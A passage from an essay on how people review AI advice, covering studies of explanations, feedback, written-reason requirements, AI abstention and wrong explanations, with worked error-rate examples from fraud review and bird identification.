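The pooled studies include almost no explanations in generated language. Schemmer and colleagues collected their articles in February 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and none of the treatments they list is a rationale from a language model. Haag searched for attributions, examples and counterfactuals. The pooled figures therefore provide very little evidence about the rationales, traces and critiques that reviewers increasingly see.

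These averages also don't measure speed. Haag notes that the analysis leaves out decision time, among other outcomes, and recommends that later analyses include it. An explanation that left accuracy unchanged would count as a failure in these averages whether it halved the time per case or doubled it.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that accuracy can also rise just because people accept more advice, as it may have done with the fake hotel reviews. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and someone who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones accepts 70% of them at random. This person is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If an explanation leads them to accept 90% of the answers, still at random, their accuracy rises to 66%, which a meta-analysis of accuracy would record as an improvement, even though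 their error detection rate falls from 30% to 10%.

### Finding out which decisions were right

Berger and colleagues think that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They checked the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected to see whether participants found out the correct answer after each case. Only ten studies had conditions with this feedback. In the typical study, people did about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback. Berger and colleagues also cite another review, which found feedback in only six of 124 studies.

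The table compares the performance of people working with an AI to that of whichever of the two did better alone. A negative number means the combination did worse.

| Conditions | Effects pooled | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
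| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Feedback was associated with an improvement of 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94) when people had explanations, but made no clear difference when they had none. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. An analyst who gets feedback could discover patterns like the one in the earlier postcode example, whereas a list of reasons without feedback may only make every verdict seem better justified.

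The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback could have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. However, the pattern kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues controlled, one at a time, for the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. The most interesting row is based on only 24 effects, and its interval includes zero.

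Feedback is harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. A bank may learn weeks later that a transfer was fraudulent, and MIT Solve will never learn what a rejected project would have achieved with funding. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that late or unreliable feedback obstructs learning. Errors may also be too rare to learn from. If 5% of the AI's outputs are wrong, a session of 30 cases contains one or two errors on average. A bank could address both problems by adding old transfers with known outcomes to analysts' caseloads, including many that the AI got wrong, and telling analysts immediately whether they were right.

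### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Designers can also change what reviewers have to do before accepting an output, without changing the explanation. Researchers call such requirements cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt quick, habitual decisions. According to *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed that people accept AI suggestions more critically when these appear after a delay or only on request.

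A ten-second delay per case adds almost three hours per 1,000 cases, unless reviewers use the wait to study the case and need less time afterwards. Advice on request adds no time when the reviewer doesn't ask for it, but the reviewer then loses whatever the AI would have detected.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the advice is the slowest way to make them check, because they have to do the whole job themselves first. In the first fraud experiment, the model's score saved the retailer's analysts about 15 seconds per payment. They would have lost that saving if they had decided first and looked at the score afterwards. Schoeffer and colleagues also warn that people may cling to their first answer and so reject good advice. They add that in many real decisions, no one makes an independent judgment before the AI gives its recommendation. A company could limit the extra time by asking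 for a first decision on only a random sample of cases, which would also show how often its reviewers disagree with the AI when it hasn't influenced them.

### Writing down a reason

Tao and colleagues tested another requirement in a data science course at an American university. Each student wrote a short proposal for analysing educational data, and GPT-4.1 then gave eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model to make four suggestions sound and four flawed. The flawed ones cited a made-up theory and references, recommended an irrelevant data source, misinterpreted possible results or proposed an unsuitable structure.

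For the main comparison, the researchers randomly assigned 129 students to two groups. Half only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the others also had to write a brief reason for every decision, including rejections. The sensitivity figures are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
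| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median seconds, students who accepted all eight | 53 | 123 |
| Median seconds, other students | 121 | 297 |
| Sensitivity | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Students who wrote reasons caught 59% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 35% for those who did not, and they did not reject more of the sound ones. In earlier experiments, most explanations had little effect on people's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Here that ability improved a great deal, although the suggestions were the same and came with no additional evidence.

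Requiring extra clicks did not have this effect. In a third group, students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately but did not have to give reasons, 31% accepted all eight.

The gain took more time. Combining the medians gives a rough average of 100 seconds for eight decisions without written reasons and 270 seconds with them. Students therefore caught about 50 flawed suggestions an hour without reasons and about 30 with them, because half of all suggestions were flawed and even careless students came across many. If only 5% were flawed and detection rates stayed the same, written reasons would catch 12 more errors per 1,000 suggestions and take about six more hours, or half an hour per extra error. That time would be well spent on catching an error in a drug dose, but not a misplaced comma.

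It isn't clear why the requirement worked. Writing a reason takes time, and students might have done as well if something else had made them spend that time on the suggestions. Being asked for reasons could also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad, but general suspicion would probably have led them to reject more of the sound ones too.

Many of the reasons were shallow. Students who accepted flawed suggestions often wrote something like "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned that it might be false. More objected that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, so they might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument. At least one student gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for rejecting every flawed suggestion. The students had to write only eight reasons, once. Someone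 who approves 200 agent actions a day would have much more incentive to paste in a stock phrase, and Tao and colleagues advise against demanding too many justifications.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI system can also give reviewers less to review by withholding advice on some cases, which researchers call abstention. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people treat the advice such a system does give. Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a way to repay debts. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's written recommendation and could then change their choice.

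One group got advice on every decision. The other was told that the AI would give advice when it judged its input useful. On two of the middle four decisions, which the researchers chose at random, this second group saw only "No advice available." On the last two decisions, both groups got advice to switch to a different, good option.

Participants who rated their own financial skills highly (the top 30% or so) took this advice 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38% if it never had. For everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how accurate they were.

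Withholding advice seems to have kept the confident participants from losing interest. When their first answer was wrong, those who got advice every time followed it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those who had sometimes gone without advice followed it 61% of the time early on and 67% later.

They also found the task less tiring. On a five-point scale of mental burden, confident participants gave an average of 2.1 with gaps and 2.6 without them, while the others gave 2.8 either way. Wolczynski and colleagues believe that this relief explains the higher acceptance, but they estimate that it accounts for about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference. They measured burden only after the decisions, so people who had taken the advice may also have remembered the task as easier.

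The advice in the experiment was never wrong, so the results can't show whether abstention makes analysts more or less likely to accept wrong advice. Following advice more readily helps when the advice is good, but an analyst who trusts a system because it withholds advice when its confidence is low may also check the advice it does give less carefully.

A real system would also not withhold verdicts at random. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and that the bank's model withholds the 100 least certain, 30 of which would have been wrong. Analysts then judge those 100 cases from scratch and review the other 900 verdicts, of which 20 are wrong. If they used to catch 80% of the errors, they missed ten. Assuming they judge the 100 cases correctly, they now miss fewer than ten as long as they catch more than half of the remaining 20. Their catch rate can therefore fall well below 80%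 before they miss more errors than they used to. It may fall somewhat, because only about 2% of the verdicts they review are now wrong and people check less when errors are rare.

### Right advice with a wrong explanation

An explanation can be wrong even when the output is right, especially when a separate model generates the explanation. For example, an AI might name a bird's species correctly while the explanation describes the markings of another species.

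In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) tested AI explanations with 136 people whose knowledge of birds varied. Participants identified birds in photographs, first alone and then with the AI's advice and an explanation. Some got explanations in words and others got example pictures, and everyone saw both correct and incorrect ones. Incorrect explanations affected how people relied on the AI and how accurate they were with its help. People also responded differently to the two formats depending on whether they preferred to take in information as words or as pictures.

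Even when the AI's advice is right, a wrong explanation can harm the reviewer in two ways. An expert may notice that the explanation describes the wrong markings and reject a correct bird identification. A beginner may accept both the identification and the explanation, and so learn something false about the species. The beginner's decision would count as correct in measures of accuracy, but the false belief could lead to errors later, when the beginner has to judge a bird without help or decide whether to overrule the AI.

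The first problem can be large when most outputs are right. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong and all 50 have a visibly bad explanation. If 10% of the 950 right verdicts also have one, there are 145 bad explanations in total. A reviewer who rejected every verdict with a bad explanation would catch all the errors, but about two thirds of the rejections would be mistakes. A reviewer who instead looked again at those 145 cases before deciding would avoid most of those mistakes, but would have more work to do.
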